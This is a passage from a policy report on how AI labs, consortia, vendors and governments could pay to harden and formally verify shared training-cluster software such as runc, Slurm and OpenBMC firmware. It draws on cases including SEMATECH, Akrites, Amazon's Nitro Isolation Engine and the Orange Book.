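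The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which looks after tools that AI agents share, charges Platinum members $350,000 in dues, or $370,000 if they do not already belong to the Linux Foundation. The first Platinum members included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so rivals in AI are willing to pay into a common budget. If seven operators split the low budget of $11 million for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware over five years, each would pay about $314,000 a year, slightly less than the Platinum dues. Under the high budget of $77 million, each would pay $2.2 million a year, about six times the dues.

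A consortium can also act as a single large customer. The Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA* describes an alliance of financial companies that would hire vendors to patch old versions of open-source packages for 12 or 24 months. The same arrangement would suit proof repair, since few firms can do it and a single operator might not have enough work to keep them busy.

### What a conditional pledge changes

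A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, commits a company to pay only if enough others do. Take the seven operators that would each gain $8 million from work costing $30 million. Suppose each signs a contract to pay $4.3 million, but only if all seven sign. One operator's choice then looks like this:

| What the other six do | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
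| All six sign | $3.7 million | Nothing |
| At least one refuses | Nothing | Nothing |

An operator never does worse by signing the contract than by refusing, and it does $3.7 million better by signing when everyone else has signed. Without the contract, an operator that drops out keeps its whole $8 million gain because the other six carry on.

A contract that takes effect only if all seven operators sign may not be credible, because if one refuses, the other six can abandon it and pay for the work themselves. The operator that refuses knows this. The same problem recurs with each further refusal until only four operators are left, the fewest that can afford the work. A threshold of four is therefore more credible than a threshold of seven, but it lets up to three operators benefit without paying. A threshold of seven also lets a company that cares little about security block the work or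 demand a discount.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed paying a bonus to everyone who signs if the project then falls short. With a bonus of $100,000, signing would be better than refusing in both rows of the table. Someone outside the group would have to guarantee the bonuses, at a cost of at most $600,000 in this example and nothing if the plan worked.

Consortia often reward members with early access, but this is a poor reward when the product is security. Suppose four operators have signed and a fifth is deciding whether to join, which would bring each member's share to $6 million. The fifth would join only if it would otherwise lose more than $6 million of its $8 million benefit, so the consortium would have to withhold most of the protection from outsiders. Votes, help with installation, or documents that members can show their own customers would be better rewards,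 because the code could stay open to everyone.

A pledge cannot make operators pay for the public's share of the benefit, but a government could match their contributions. In the example where the seven operators would gain $21 million in total and the public $40 million, a dollar-for-dollar match would leave the operators to raise only $15 million. Each would pay about $2.1 million for a benefit of $3 million, and the government would pay $15 million for a public benefit of $40 million.

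### SEMATECH

American chip makers and the US government tried such a match in 1987, after Japanese companies had overtaken the American ones in the world market. Fourteen companies, including AMD, IBM, Intel and Texas Instruments, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. Each paid 1% of its chip sales a year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Many also sent engineers to the consortium's plant in Austin, Texas. The members raised about $100 million a year, and the government matched it through DARPA.

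SEMATECH's members first planned to develop better manufacturing processes together. But they competed on those processes, and the companies with the best processes were reluctant to share them. Within a few years the consortium had turned to strengthening the American suppliers of chip-making equipment, from whom all the members bought. Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left in 1993.

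Some outsiders were angrier. T.J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, complained that the minimum dues were too high for small companies and that members got the first chance to buy equipment developed partly with public money.

Economists still disagree about what SEMATECH achieved. American companies regained the lead in chip sales in the early 1990s, but it is hard to give the consortium much of the credit because Intel was doing very well in microprocessors, Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japanese ones, and the United States had a trade agreement with Japan. In 1996 Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They thought the members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Public money might instead have replaced private money, and the estimate alone doesn't show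 which explanation is right.

SEMATECH stopped taking federal money after 1996 and continued for almost two more decades, so a federal match does not have to be permanent. Its change of goals is also a warning against jointly funding work on which members compete. AI labs compete on their training code and would guard it as closely as chip makers guarded their processes. A joint fund would be better spent on firmware, runtimes and schedulers, which the labs get from the same few sources, much as SEMATECH's members bought their equipment.

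### Akrites

Poireault counts at least five projects and coalitions that companies announced within two months in 2026 to protect open-source software from AI-assisted attackers. The AI labs are most involved in Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June with seed money from Alpha-Omega. Its founding members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, along with banks, telecoms companies and security firms.

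Akrites runs a shared team that collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates, prepares patches and agrees with maintainers on when to publish them. If a critical package has no active maintainer, the team will maintain it. At the launch, Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs, a founding member, said that fewer than 5% of the thousands of open-source flaws validated in recent months had patches.

Each member of Akrites must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership level, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The launch announcement lists 19 founding members, if Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub count as one. They would supply 19 to 190 engineers, worth $5 million to $53 million a year at the Great Refactor's rate of $280,000 each. Three engineers from each member would be worth about as much as the high budget for a runtime,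 a scheduler and BMC firmware.

Akrites was still being set up two months after the launch. It had received thousands of reports, and Christopher Robinson, its chief technology officer, estimated that 30% were duplicates. The platform for handling reports was a first draft, and Robinson expected it to start taking automated reports in September.

The founders of Akrites mention AI labs among the organisations they want to protect, so fixing a flaw in runc or OpenBMC would seem to fit its purpose. But the launch announcement names no runtime, scheduler or firmware project. Perron (2026), who directs the response team, explained on a security mailing list that the team will validate each finding, merge duplicates and prepare a patch before contacting a project. This should save maintainers a lot of work, but repairing flaws does not replace a badly designed component or show that no flaws remain.

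Some open-source developers distrust the companies behind Akrites. Perez (2026) quotes a message in which Eli Schwartz accuses the Linux Foundation's backers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA, of themselves putting users at risk. Schwartz had also heard that members could pay their dues in AI credits, but *Infosecurity Magazine* mentions only fees and engineers. If Schwartz is right, some of the dues, like Anthropic's donated credits, cannot be used to pay human reviewers.

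### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open tools for protecting software and AI agents. It had more than 120 members by 4 August, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists several partners that make hardware or software training clusters need. Anyscale maintains Ray, Intel makes processors, and Dell, HPE and Lenovo build servers. AMD, Google and Meta are not on the list, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not join. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei stayed out because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models, which anyone may download, into weapons.

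The Open Secure AI Alliance's plans focus more on AI agents than on cluster security. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* calls for open, testable runtimes and includes isolation and hardware identity in its description of a secure system, but these runtimes are mainly for agents. NVIDIA's OpenShell, for example, restricts what an agent can see and do, whereas runc creates the containers in which any program might run. Most of the contributions so far are members' own tools for building, testing or watching agents.

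Two of them could still be useful in a cluster. HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let programs prove their identity to one another. That would help with software like Ray, which by design trusts everything inside the private network. Amazon contributes Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what. Amazon's engineers have used the Lean proof checker to prove properties of a model of Cedar, and they test the working code against that model. A scheduler that used Cedar to decide whether a user may run a job would have stronger assurance at its most sensitive point, though somebody would still have to connect the two and write correct rules. Amazon paid for those proofs itself, so they don't show that the Alliance can finance such work.

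The members' main joint project is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal to collect reports of AI incidents and near misses in confidence and turn them into shared controls. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that investigators could ask whether a cloud provider had undermined controls that others were relying on. They might well discover weaknesses in cluster software, but somebody else would have to pay to remove them.

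Soon after the launch, Alan Shimel, who runs the technology publisher Techstrong, argued in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Needs One Open Home* that the Alliance would remain NVIDIA's initiative as long as NVIDIA convened, funded, branded and directed it, even if all the technology was open source. NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after launching it.

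The move addresses formal control, but NVIDIA's interests have not changed. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that the Alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA sells chips to the companies that run such models. The argument for open models may still be correct, but it is unrelated to hardening Slurm, and a fund for cluster software would need the support of labs that reject that argument.

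### The SL5 Task Force and the Frontier Model Forum

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, deals more directly with training clusters. By March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, it had a small core team leading about 100 technical participants from frontier labs, government and data centre companies, and a separate group of executives giving advice. They thank, among others, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, and Dominic Rizzo, who used to lead the OpenTitan project. The people thanked do not necessarily endorse the whole draft.

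The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to reach it within six months of deciding to. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now.

Six months is far too short to write and verify the core of a scheduler. Even if AI did most of the proofs, operators would still have to agree on the specification, test the result on real workloads and install it on thousands of machines. Somebody therefore has to pay for the software before any lab has decided to use it. This makes it a kind of insurance, which a lab may be reluctant to buy alone while its rivals spend their money on chips. A conditional pledge would suit this problem well.

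The SL5 Task Force is unlikely to pay for the software itself. It is a project of a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology, and *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* names no funders. Its plans include a standard, a roadmap, working prototypes and proposals for joint research with agencies such as DARPA, but not years of maintenance for finished software. The Task Force would be more useful for deciding what a hardened runtime or scheduler must do, which its participants know better than most funders.

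The Frontier Model Forum has the opposite strengths. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members could afford the high budget many times over, and they are few enough to notice if one of them does not pay. The Forum publishes security guidance, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It also started an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million with the help of philanthropists, but the fund pays for outside research, such as ways to test models for dangerous abilities. As far as is publicly known, the Forum has not paid anyone to harden shared cluster software. It would be a natural place to negotiate a pledge, though NVIDIA would have to join the talks if the work included Slurm.

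### Xen and Caliptra

Rivals have already paid jointly for evidence that a shared component is sound. Xen is an open-source hypervisor, and companies that want to use it in cars, aircraft or factory robots have to show safety assessors that it behaves predictably. Each company used to prepare much of the same evidence separately. AMD, the engineering firm EPAM and the chip maker Renesas now share that work, according to the Linux Foundation's *Xen Project Launches Shared Functional Initiative for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026). They have written safety requirements, described Xen's architecture, analysed how the design could fail, and built tests.

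The Xen Project set up a Safety Committee in August 2026 to maintain its safety material and created a new membership class to help fund it. These members choose voting representatives, help set priorities and get access to the committee's working documents. Xen's source code remains free to everyone. The project can charge for access to the safety documents without weakening anyone's security, because companies that only want to run Xen do not need them.

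Xen is only a partial model for a training cluster. The members still have to get their own products certified, and a safety assessor mainly looks for accidental failures rather than attacks by an intelligence service. But formal verification also starts from a clear list of what the hypervisor must do, so much of this work would carry over.

The four companies that founded Caliptra, the open root of trust, contributed engineers and designs rather than paying into a large common fund. Each could have built its own root of trust, but Google and Microsoft, which design chips and also buy them from several makers, would then have had to check a different one in every product. The companies kept contributing after the first version and added protection against future quantum computers in the second.

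Only three or four companies started each of the two projects, so the others would have noticed if one didn't contribute. Each component was small and changed slowly, and no backer expected to win customers by having a better version than the others. Most importantly, each backer needed the component for its own product. A company can't sell a car computer without safety evidence, and it may have to replace a chip if the root of trust has an error. The benefit to each backer was probably larger than its share of the cost, which made free riding much less tempting.

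BMC firmware fits this pattern fairly well, because the large cloud companies and server makers all need it and few customers choose a server for its BMC. A scheduler such as Slurm fits less well, because no lab has to show anyone evidence about it before training a model.

### Antitrust law and secret fixes

American competition law can allow joint funding. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against any harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies that notify the government of their venture risk only ordinary damages if they lose a lawsuit, not the usual triple damages. Congress later extended the law to joint production and to organisations that set standards.

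The legal risk grows when members agree on more than the shared code. Seven operators could pay for verified BMC firmware together, but if they also agreed to boycott every server maker that did not ship it, those makers might sue. It would be safer to publish a standard and let each operator decide what to buy. Members also must not discuss prices at their meetings. The European Union's general exemption for joint research by competitors applies only up to a combined market share of 25%, so the largest labs might need a separate legal assessment of their agreement.

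Members may also be tempted to keep fixes to themselves. Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, gives its security partners a feed of flaws that are not yet public. According to Chainguard (2026), the partners use it to protect their customers before a patch is ready, and Athena then passes its findings to Akrites so that maintainers can fix the original software. Until they do, the partners' customers are safer than other users.

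Some secrecy is reasonable. Once a patch is public, attackers can use AI to work out which flaw it closes. The Akrites founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls an undisclosed flaw in widely used software "in effect, a weapon" and acknowledges that each additional party that knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that a flaw is secret if an AI model can find it, and worries that confidentiality will only delay the fixes. A developer replied that the models need expert guidance once the easy flaws are gone. Corbet's worry seems more justified for flaws that several people have already reported, and the number of duplicate reports reaching Akrites suggests there are many such flaws. Large groups are also bad at keeping secrets, as the early disclosure of the EDK II flaw showed.

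Some open-source licences do more than others to prevent a consortium from keeping its fixes private. Slurm is under the GPL, so a consortium that gave its members a hardened version could not lawfully stop them from sharing it. Runc and Kubernetes use the Apache licence, which allows private versions. For those projects, the consortium's founding contract would have to require publication, perhaps within 90 days of finishing a fix.

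### How would a joint fund do on the five tests?

A joint fund could easily be large enough. Seven operators could cover the high budget by paying $2.2 million a year each, which is less than one day's worth of their clusters' purchase price.

How long the funding lasts depends on the contract. Members who pay yearly dues can leave when budgets are tight or the goals change, as three companies left SEMATECH. A five-year pledge would protect the people who repair proofs from such departures, and it would cost each operator no more than $11 million.

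The members' engineers know how training clusters work and how they fail, which is an advantage over most public funds, but few of these engineers are experts in formal verification. The members could let the SL5 Task Force draft the requirements and pay a specialist firm to check the proofs, as long as that firm did not write them.

A fund to harden Slurm would need NVIDIA as a member, so its hardest problem would be staying neutral. If votes depended on dues, NVIDIA could buy a large share of the votes on software that AMD's customers also use. Giving each company one vote would be fairer, and the contract could require finished work to be tested on at least two makers' chips before the fund paid for it.

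A joint fund's clearest advantage over DARPA, the German fund and Alpha-Omega is reach, because its members run the clusters. They could install a hardened runtime or scheduler themselves and learn quickly if it slowed training. For firmware, they would also need help from the companies that build the machines. Labs that want verified BMC firmware should therefore recruit at least one large server maker and a BMC chip maker, such as Taiwan's ASPEED, before they start.

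## Can vendors pay and charge their customers?

A vendor can fund work on open-source software without needing rivals to agree on anything. It hires engineers, sells each customer a separate support contract, and pays the engineers from the income. Red Hat, which IBM bought in 2019, has done this for decades and employs many developers of Linux, Kubernetes and Kata Containers. But the newest products of this kind mainly serve banks, and the best recent example of high assurance, a verified part of Amazon's cloud, is not open source.

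### What customers buy when the code is free

A support contract usually gives the customer a tested version that the vendor will maintain for years, with quick fixes even after the original project has dropped that version. The vendor's engineers respond when something breaks. The vendor also accepts some legal responsibility, which open-source licences normally disclaim entirely.

A vendor can refuse support to anyone who hasn't paid, so support works as one of Olson's selective incentives. Suppose a vendor sells each of the seven operators five years of support for a scheduler for $10 million, and providing it costs $5 million per customer. That leaves the vendor $35 million, enough for the $30 million hardening job. An operator that drops out still gets the hardened code but loses the support, so it has a reason to keep paying whatever the other six do.

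The vendor isn't obliged to spend the $35 million on hardening, though. If it does and publishes the result, a competitor can copy the code and offer similar support for $6 million. The first vendor then has to cut its price or withhold some of its work.

Red Hat has faced this problem with its main product, the Linux distribution RHEL. Other groups used to turn RHEL's public source code into nearly identical distributions, some of them free, and in June 2023 Red Hat stopped publishing the exact source to everyone. It still publishes CentOS Stream, the version from which it builds RHEL, so SiliconANGLE's *IBM, Red Hat launch $5B Project Lightwell to boost open-source security* (2026) is only partly right to describe RHEL's code as publicly available. Customers get the exact source, but Red Hat can end a customer's subscription for republishing it.

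Customers also pay only for what they expect to benefit them, so a vendor cannot profitably sell them work that mainly protects the public. Slurm fits this pattern, since its support contracts paid for competent upkeep for about 15 years before NVIDIA bought SchedMD but never paid for a move away from C.

### IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell

In May, IBM (2026) announced Project Lightwell, a subscription service for fixing flaws in open-source software, with "a $5 billion commitment" and more than 20,000 engineers. It did not say how it would divide the money or how many years the money would cover. At the Great Refactor's rate of $280,000 per engineer per year, 20,000 full-time engineers would cost $5.6 billion a year, more than the whole commitment. Many of IBM's engineers probably have other duties, or already did similar work at IBM and Red Hat. The $5 billion is therefore a poor guide to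 how much new money is going into open-source security.

The service went on sale on 8 July. Its basic tier, Lightwell Network, started with more than 6,500 repaired packages, including Java and Python packages, according to IBM (2026). Red Hat's engineers and AI tools backport each fix, meaning they add it to the older versions that companies run. A bank, for example, can then fix a vulnerability without moving to a new version that might break its other software. Subscribers receive signed builds, the source code and a list of what each build contains.

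The more exclusive tier, Clearinghouse Premier, lets members report a flaw in confidence and ask for a fix to their own version before the flaw becomes public. Only financial companies can join so far. IBM plans to admit government, healthcare and telecoms next, and has not mentioned AI labs.

Red Hat's policy is to submit every security fix to the original project, so non-subscribers should benefit too. But maintainers have to review and accept the fixes, and IBM did not say how many they had accepted. A project may also have no place to merge a fix for a five-year-old version it no longer maintains.

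None of this is aimed at the software that runs a training cluster. The July catalogue contains packages that applications use, while runc, Slurm and OpenBMC work at lower levels. But IBM wants to extend the service to AI frameworks, and Red Hat already supports Linux and Kubernetes for paying customers. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers. The early adopters were banks and card networks such as JPMorganChase and Visa, which run a lot of old Java and have far more reason to pay for backports than for a verified scheduler.

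### Chainguard's Athena

Athena also does repair, but it starts with flaws that its members have found themselves. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had used AI models to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. Members submit such findings through an encrypted portal, and Chainguard removes duplicates and builds repaired versions. Chainguard's *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks* sets out who gets what, and when:

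| Stage | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before disclosure | Athena members | Private builds with the fix |
| Before disclosure | Security and network companies | Details that help them block attacks on their customers |
| Disclosure day | All customers of Chainguard's library service | The fix |
| Disclosure day, if only old versions are affected | Everyone | Patch files |
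| After the hand-over to Akrites | Users of the original project | A fix in the upstream code, if the maintainers accept it |

The last stage, getting fixes into the upstream code, is the hardest. In July Chainguard's *Expanding Athena* reported that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities had been processed in three weeks, but that only about 6% of the findings from one major, unnamed programme reach the upstream code. Many maintainers are unreachable, exhausted or no longer involved. Chainguard estimates that careful disclosure might reach half of the projects at best. It expected the first upstream fixes in July, and Athena's disclosures began on 28 September.

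Chainguard warns that without coordination every cloud company and vendor will "quietly fork the same critical dependencies" and nobody will know what has been fixed. Athena's private builds are forks too, though they are meant to be temporary. They also put outsiders at risk, because an attacker who obtained a member's build could compare it with the public version, find the flaw and use it against anyone still waiting for the fix.

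At least one frontier lab already buys from a vendor of this kind. Chainguard lists OpenAI and the server maker HPE among its customers but does not say what either buys.

### Amazon's verified isolation engine

Amazon has gone much further than repair in its own cloud, where its hypervisor keeps different customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon based the original Nitro Hypervisor on Linux's KVM and did not design it for verification. Besides keeping virtual machines apart, that hypervisor managed devices and other Amazon features.

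They therefore moved the isolation into a new, much smaller program in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the old hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access their contents. It has to send requests to the engine, which checks each one. The helicopter team in HACMS took the same approach when it put seL4 underneath Linux.

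Saidi reports in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that Amazon proved the verified operations do what their specification says, never fail with a runtime error and never misuse memory. Amazon also proved that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data.

The proof that data stays private uses a method called noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer, such as a neighbouring virtual machine, cannot tell states s and t apart. The proof then has to show, for each operation the engine can perform, that:

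if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Suppose two machines each have one public and one private register, and only the private registers differ. If a program sets the public register to 1 depending on the private value, the public registers can end up different too, and an observer could then infer something about the private value. The proof shows that the modelled system has no such leaks, apart from those the specification deliberately permits.

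Amazon's model and proofs had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced them in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and 330,000 when the engine went into general use in June 2026. seL4's first proof had about 200,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*. If each line took as long to produce as it did for seL4, Amazon's proofs would have needed about 34 person-years, or $10 million at $308,000 per person-year. This is a rough guess, because Amazon has not published the cost and had better tools than the seL4 team.

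The proofs assume that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly, and they do not yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the operations for managing virtual machines as verified, along with some of the error handling. They have not yet verified the handling of interrupts or PCI devices. That gap matters for AI because a host usually connects to its accelerators and network cards through PCI. The engine also runs only on machines with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, so it is evidence of what a company can do to protect training hosts, but it does not yet protect them.

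Amazon has published the tools it used to verify the engine, but not the engine itself. The team reasoned about Rust code with AutoCorrode, an open-source library. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) describes Amazon's use of Verus, a separate open-source proof tool, for key components of the engine. Saidi plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Inspection would help customers decide whether to trust Amazon, but it would not let a lab install the engine in its own cluster.

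### Would the largest operators sooner build their own?

Amazon evidently would pay the full cost of verifying its isolation engine to keep it private. Splitting a $10 million proof equally among seven companies would have saved it about $9 million. Its cloud business takes in well over $100 billion a year, so keeping the engine private pays off if it raises the business's profit margin by even 0.01 percentage points for one year. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Matt Garman, who runs that business, told customers that Nitro's security was among the "things that you can only get here" for NVIDIA workloads. He meant Nitro as a whole, not the verified engine, but the commercial reason for keeping the engine private is the same.

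Building privately is also easier. Amazon's team designed the engine for verification from the start and wrote it in a restricted form of Rust without features that are hard to reason about. KVM's maintainers would have to persuade developers at many companies to accept such limits.

But Mulligan credits seL4 and two academic hypervisor projects, CertiKOS and SeKVM, as inspirations for the private engine. Amazon therefore benefited from Australia's public spending on seL4, and it gave back proof tools that anyone trying to verify an open hypervisor could use.

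Amazon also gives fixes away when it has less to gain from keeping them. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports that Amazon engineers combined AI with automated reasoning to find more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects, and shared fixes with the maintainers. Most customers cannot yet use the tool that found the bugs. Brooker distinguishes these rare timing and concurrency bugs from the security flaws that attackers usually exploit, so the work improves reliability more than it protects against state attackers.

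A company's products seem to determine which work it shares. Google and Microsoft shared their work on Caliptra, which helps them as buyers of chips. But a cloud company sells isolation, so it has a reason to keep its best version of that private. An AI lab doesn't sell isolation and should be more willing to share, though the leading labs employ few maintainers.

### Vendors and the five tests

IBM could cover the high budget of $77 million for a runtime, a scheduler and BMC firmware with 1.5% of its Lightwell commitment, but it might not find enough customers for the result. Split among 500 clusters of all sizes, the budget comes to about $31,000 a year per cluster, before any vendor profit. Most of those customers would be universities and ordinary companies that do not expect a top-priority attack by a major state, so they would reasonably choose a cheaper supplier.

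Vendors can provide longer-lasting funding than any payer discussed so far. Subscriptions renew, and the same income can pay for new features and for repairing any proofs they break. Amazon has promised to maintain its proofs as the engine changes, and it has a strong reason to keep that promise while it advertises them. The arrangement is less secure for customers than for the vendor's staff, because a vendor can raise prices or drop a product. Nor-Tech's complaints about Bright Computing after NVIDIA bought it show how a change of owner can affect customers who have built their systems around one supplier.

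Vendors' staff know the code well and have to deal with the consequences of bad fixes, which is an advantage over a fund that pays for work and then ends its involvement. Fewer vendors have shown that they can judge a formal proof. Amazon has, but Lightwell and Athena have so far published evidence only that they can repair code.

A vendor could also be the extremely reliable source that RAND wants for any outside software at SL5, since its staff have examined and signed the code. But the vendor's legal responsibility is limited, because vendors commonly cap what they owe at roughly the fees a customer has paid, and a stolen frontier model would be worth vastly more. Futurum Group's *IBM and Red Hat Bet $5B* raises the concern that Lightwell concentrates trust in one supplier. Such concentration also makes the supplier a target. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had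 hidden malicious code in software updates from the American company SolarWinds, and as many as 18,000 organisations had installed them.

Vendors do worst on neutrality. Selling to any lab that can pay is neutral in one sense, but a vendor profits from the difference between what its customers get and what everyone else gets. Under Red Hat's policy that difference should be temporary, at least for current versions, but for Amazon's engine it is permanent unless Amazon changes its mind. Slurm's main vendor is NVIDIA, which competes with the chip suppliers of some Slurm users.

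A vendor can spread verified code widely among its customers but has little reach beyond them. Amazon's engine is always on, and InfoQ (2026) reports that Graviton chips supply more than half of the processor capacity Amazon adds, so its customers could adopt the verified code very quickly by the standards of this field. A lab that owns its machines gets nothing from it. For BMC firmware, an existing supplier such as AMI, which already sells a product based on OpenBMC, could put a verified core into many makers' servers without persuading each operator. It would do so only if the server makers paid more for it, and they have little reason to until their own customers ask for it.

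## Can procurement rules, product law or levies make users pay?

Besides paying for hardening themselves, governments can push companies to pay for it. They can refuse to buy unhardened products, restrict the sale of insecure ones, or charge every large user and spend the money on the code. In the 1980s the United States tried to create a market for high-assurance software by grading products, but got very little such software. From December 2027 an EU law will require manufacturers to share their fixes with open-source projects. A compulsory levy could pay for much more, even at a tiny rate, but no government is publicly known to charge one for this purpose.

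### How a rule becomes money for an upstream project

Suppose a government buys 50,000 eight-chip AI servers over five years, and its tender requires BMC firmware with a verified core. The firmware work would cost about $26 million, one component's share of the $77 million high budget. A server maker that wins the whole order could cover this by adding $800 to the price of each server, which would raise $40 million. At $50,000 a chip, including the network and building, each server costs $400,000, so the surcharge is 0.2%.

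The money can leak away at every step before it reaches OpenBMC:

| Step | What should happen | How the money leaks away |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The tender demands a verified core | Officials waive the demand or accept a signed form |
| Supplier's duty | The server maker pays for hardening | It pays for paperwork, or stops bidding |
| Supplier's choice | It improves OpenBMC itself | It hardens a private copy or buys closed firmware |
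| Upstream review | Maintainers accept the work and keep it up | Nobody pays for their time |
| Price | The government pays $800 more per server | A rival offers an ordinary server for less, and officials buy that |

Waivers weaken the rule most. If officials waive it for half of the servers, the surcharge brings in $20 million and the server maker loses $6 million. A maker that expects this loss will not start the work, so officials will have no compliant server to buy when the tender opens and will have to waive the rule for every server.

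Companies also tend to keep a private copy when they should contribute to the upstream project. In the Linux Foundation's survey, an average private fork took about 60 hours of work per release. At the Great Refactor's rate of pay, that costs roughly $8,000. Ten releases would cost $81,000, or about 15 weeks of an engineer's pay. If getting a change accepted upstream takes more work than that, the private copy is cheaper, even without counting the advantage over rivals that the company gains from it. A verified core would probably cost more to keep separate than an average fork, because ordinary updates could break its proof.

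The buyer can use the contract to require an open licence, make the supplier pay for maintainers' review time, and hold back part of the price until the code is public. Holding the money until the maintainers accept the code would be risky, since that would let them block the supplier's payment.

### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, in August 1983. The department had previously paid research contractors to build secure operating systems. Under the new plan, companies would build them as commercial products, and a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) would grade them. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that the centre expected vendors to start near the bottom of the scale and move up as customers demanded more.

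| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Basic control over who can open which files | 1 |
| C2 | Control and audit records for individual users | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels on data, and rules that enforce them | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security policy and a more structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A small security core that controls all access | 5 |
| A1 | Proof that the design follows the policy | 4 |

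Some products appear more than once because the centre evaluated several versions. Even the four A1 results fell short of what seL4 later achieved, because A1 required a proof about the design, not the code. Early drafts of the criteria had included a higher class for verified code, but the final version mentioned it only as a future possibility.

Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the time, aimed for A1, the top rating, with a hypervisor for its VAX computers. Its engineers conceived the hypervisor, called the VAX security kernel, in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984. Full field tests at customers' sites began only in late 1989. They went well, and the team believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled it in 1990.

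Steven Lipner, who managed the project and made that decision, concluded that too few customers would buy the kernel to make it profitable. Some of his colleagues disagreed. The builders' published accounts give several reasons for the weak demand. American export controls on B3 and A1 systems would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. The team had designed the kernel for a VAX model that was by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers were also moving from large shared computers to workstations. Digital could have fixed the technical problems, but Lipner did not expect sales to repay the cost.

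Honeywell did bring an A1 system to market, but it sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version and never recovered its costs. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so Honeywell stopped the formal work and aimed for B3.

Government buyers caused part of the problem. Their tenders often implied that strong security was required, but officials later waived or weakened the requirement. Evaluations could take years, so a highly rated product was usually expensive and out of date when it went on sale. This gave officials a good reason to buy something else.

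A purchasing rule worked better at the bottom of the scale. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The centre completed 24 evaluations across all classes from 1984 to 1991 and 52 from 1992 to 1998. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so agencies could hardly avoid buying one. But Lipner thinks vendors might have included C2's features without the rule. By the late 1990s it was also clear that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others.

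Vendors also spent much of their money on documents. The centre's evaluators asked for detailed design descriptions even at C2 and B1, where the Orange Book required little. According to Lipner, vendors hired people to write these descriptions for the evaluators, and the descriptions were of no use to the vendors' own programmers.

Lipner concludes that the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built their products. *NetTop 8 Years Later*, an account of a later NSA project, agrees and adds that the agency's Fortezza encryption card also lost out on cost, convenience and compatibility. Governments also buy only a small share of the world's AI chips, so a rule covering only their purchases could fail for the same reason.

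Two changes favour such a rule. AI could shorten the proof work, so a verified product would be less likely to be obsolete by the time it ships. Engineers can also put a small verified core under existing software, as the HACMS team did with its helicopter, so customers need not give up features like Ethernet. Neither change helps a supplier whose customer can waive the requirement. A government that wants verified firmware should therefore promise to buy a fixed number of servers at a fixed price if the firmware passes an agreed test.

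### What US purchasing rules require now

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government began to ask its software suppliers for written assurances. From 2024, suppliers had to sign a form stating, among other things, that they built their software in secure environments, tracked where its parts came from and checked it for vulnerabilities. The maintainers of the open-source components in their products did not have to sign anything, and suppliers did not have to pay them.

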